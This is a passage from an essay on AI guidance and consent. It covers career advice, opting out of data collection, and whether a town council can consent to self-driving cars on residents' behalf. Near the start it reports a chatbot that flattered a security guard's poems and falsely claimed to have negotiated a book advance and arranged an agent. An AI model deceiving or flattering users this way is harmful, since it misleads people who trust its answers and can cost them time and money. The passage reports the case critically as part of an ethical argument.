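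Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who spent months showing his poems to a chatbot. It praised them, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance and a 30 percent royalty, and sent him to a real address to meet an agent, but no agent came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji also describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is changing the jobs she hopes to get.

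Neither case quite proves the point. The chatbot gave the guard false information, so ordinary deception explains what went wrong. The student faced an unpredictable labour market, as people choosing a trade often have. A better example might be a woman who asks an AI agent to help her find a job. It ranks the openings, rewrites her CV, applies to forty firms and arranges the interviews, and she approves each step. By the time it shows her a contract in another city, she has turned down two local jobs and given notice on her flat. She can still refuse the contract, but the choice that mattered was approving the ranking weeks ago, after only a glance.

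Ji wants AI systems to make clear what they can't predict, such as whether someone will come to value the life that a recommendation leads to. Ji also wants guidance to take account of how much a mistake would harm the person receiving it. A well-connected graduate can compare a chatbot's career advice with what her relatives and teachers tell her, but someone without such contacts may get no other advice. Ji also asks companies and institutions to restore options that bad guidance has closed off, by keeping records of the assumptions behind it and helping people return to paths they gave up. It would often be hard to prove that the guidance made someone lose a particular opportunity. Ji's simpler request, that systems keep alternatives visible until a person commits to one, would have helped the woman with the ranking.

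### When many people are affected at once

Some uses of AI leave people no way to refuse as individuals. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, considers the two usual ways of avoiding data collection. A user can turn off some of an app's settings, but companies may fill the gaps with data from other apps. For example, she might hide her location from a social network but still have to share it with a taxi service. She can also give up her smartphone, but she would lose much of her contact with her community. Kane sees more hope in people acting together, like the Californian rideshare drivers who have begun to organise against self-driving cars.

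Bystanders can't even change an AI system's settings. In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, first published by TDWI, Green (2023) observes that nobody asks people to sign a consent form before a self-driving car hits them. He contrasts this with surgery and even installing an app, where people at least sign or click something.

Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a town of 10,000 people would allow self-driving cars only if every resident agreed, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting. If they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The same rule would also have blocked ordinary cars and probably buses.

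Carol Gould, a political philosopher, argues that democratic institutions can serve as mechanisms of informed consent, or at least help create rules that make it possible. This idea has some appeal for AI. A council can hire engineers, question the company and read the accident reports, so it could understand the cars far better than most residents. If a patient can let someone she trusts decide for her, perhaps a town can let its council decide for it.

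*Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* replies that democracy can't be a way of consenting at all, informed or otherwise. It adds that voters' ignorance and irrationality make it harder for democracies to produce good rules about consent. The first objection seems right about individual rights, because consent waives the rights of the person who gives it, and a resident's neighbours can't waive hers by outvoting her. A patient chooses her proxy and can usually dismiss him, but a resident who voted against the council is still bound by its decision.

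On this second view, a vote instead settles whether the council may legitimately impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. That depends partly on whether everyone had a say, whether the risk falls mainly on one neighbourhood, and whether the town can reverse the decision. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen takes a similar approach to data. Dataversity reports that she thinks the task is to build institutions that represent the interests of whole populations and decide between those interests, rather than to give each person control over their own data.

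In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst discusses a study that exposed Reddit users to AI-written messages without their consent. She accepts that researchers may sometimes do without consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must then tell people as soon as possible what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst describes the agreement of the forum's moderators as "another level", which researchers also need when they study a community. The moderators' permission to study the forum does not count as consent from its users.

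Gould's view is most convincing where the group itself holds the right in question. A town controls its streets, so its council can let a company drive its cars on them, and no resident has a veto. But that permission doesn't waive a pedestrian's right not to be run over. If one of the cars injures her, the company can't defend itself by saying that the town consented.
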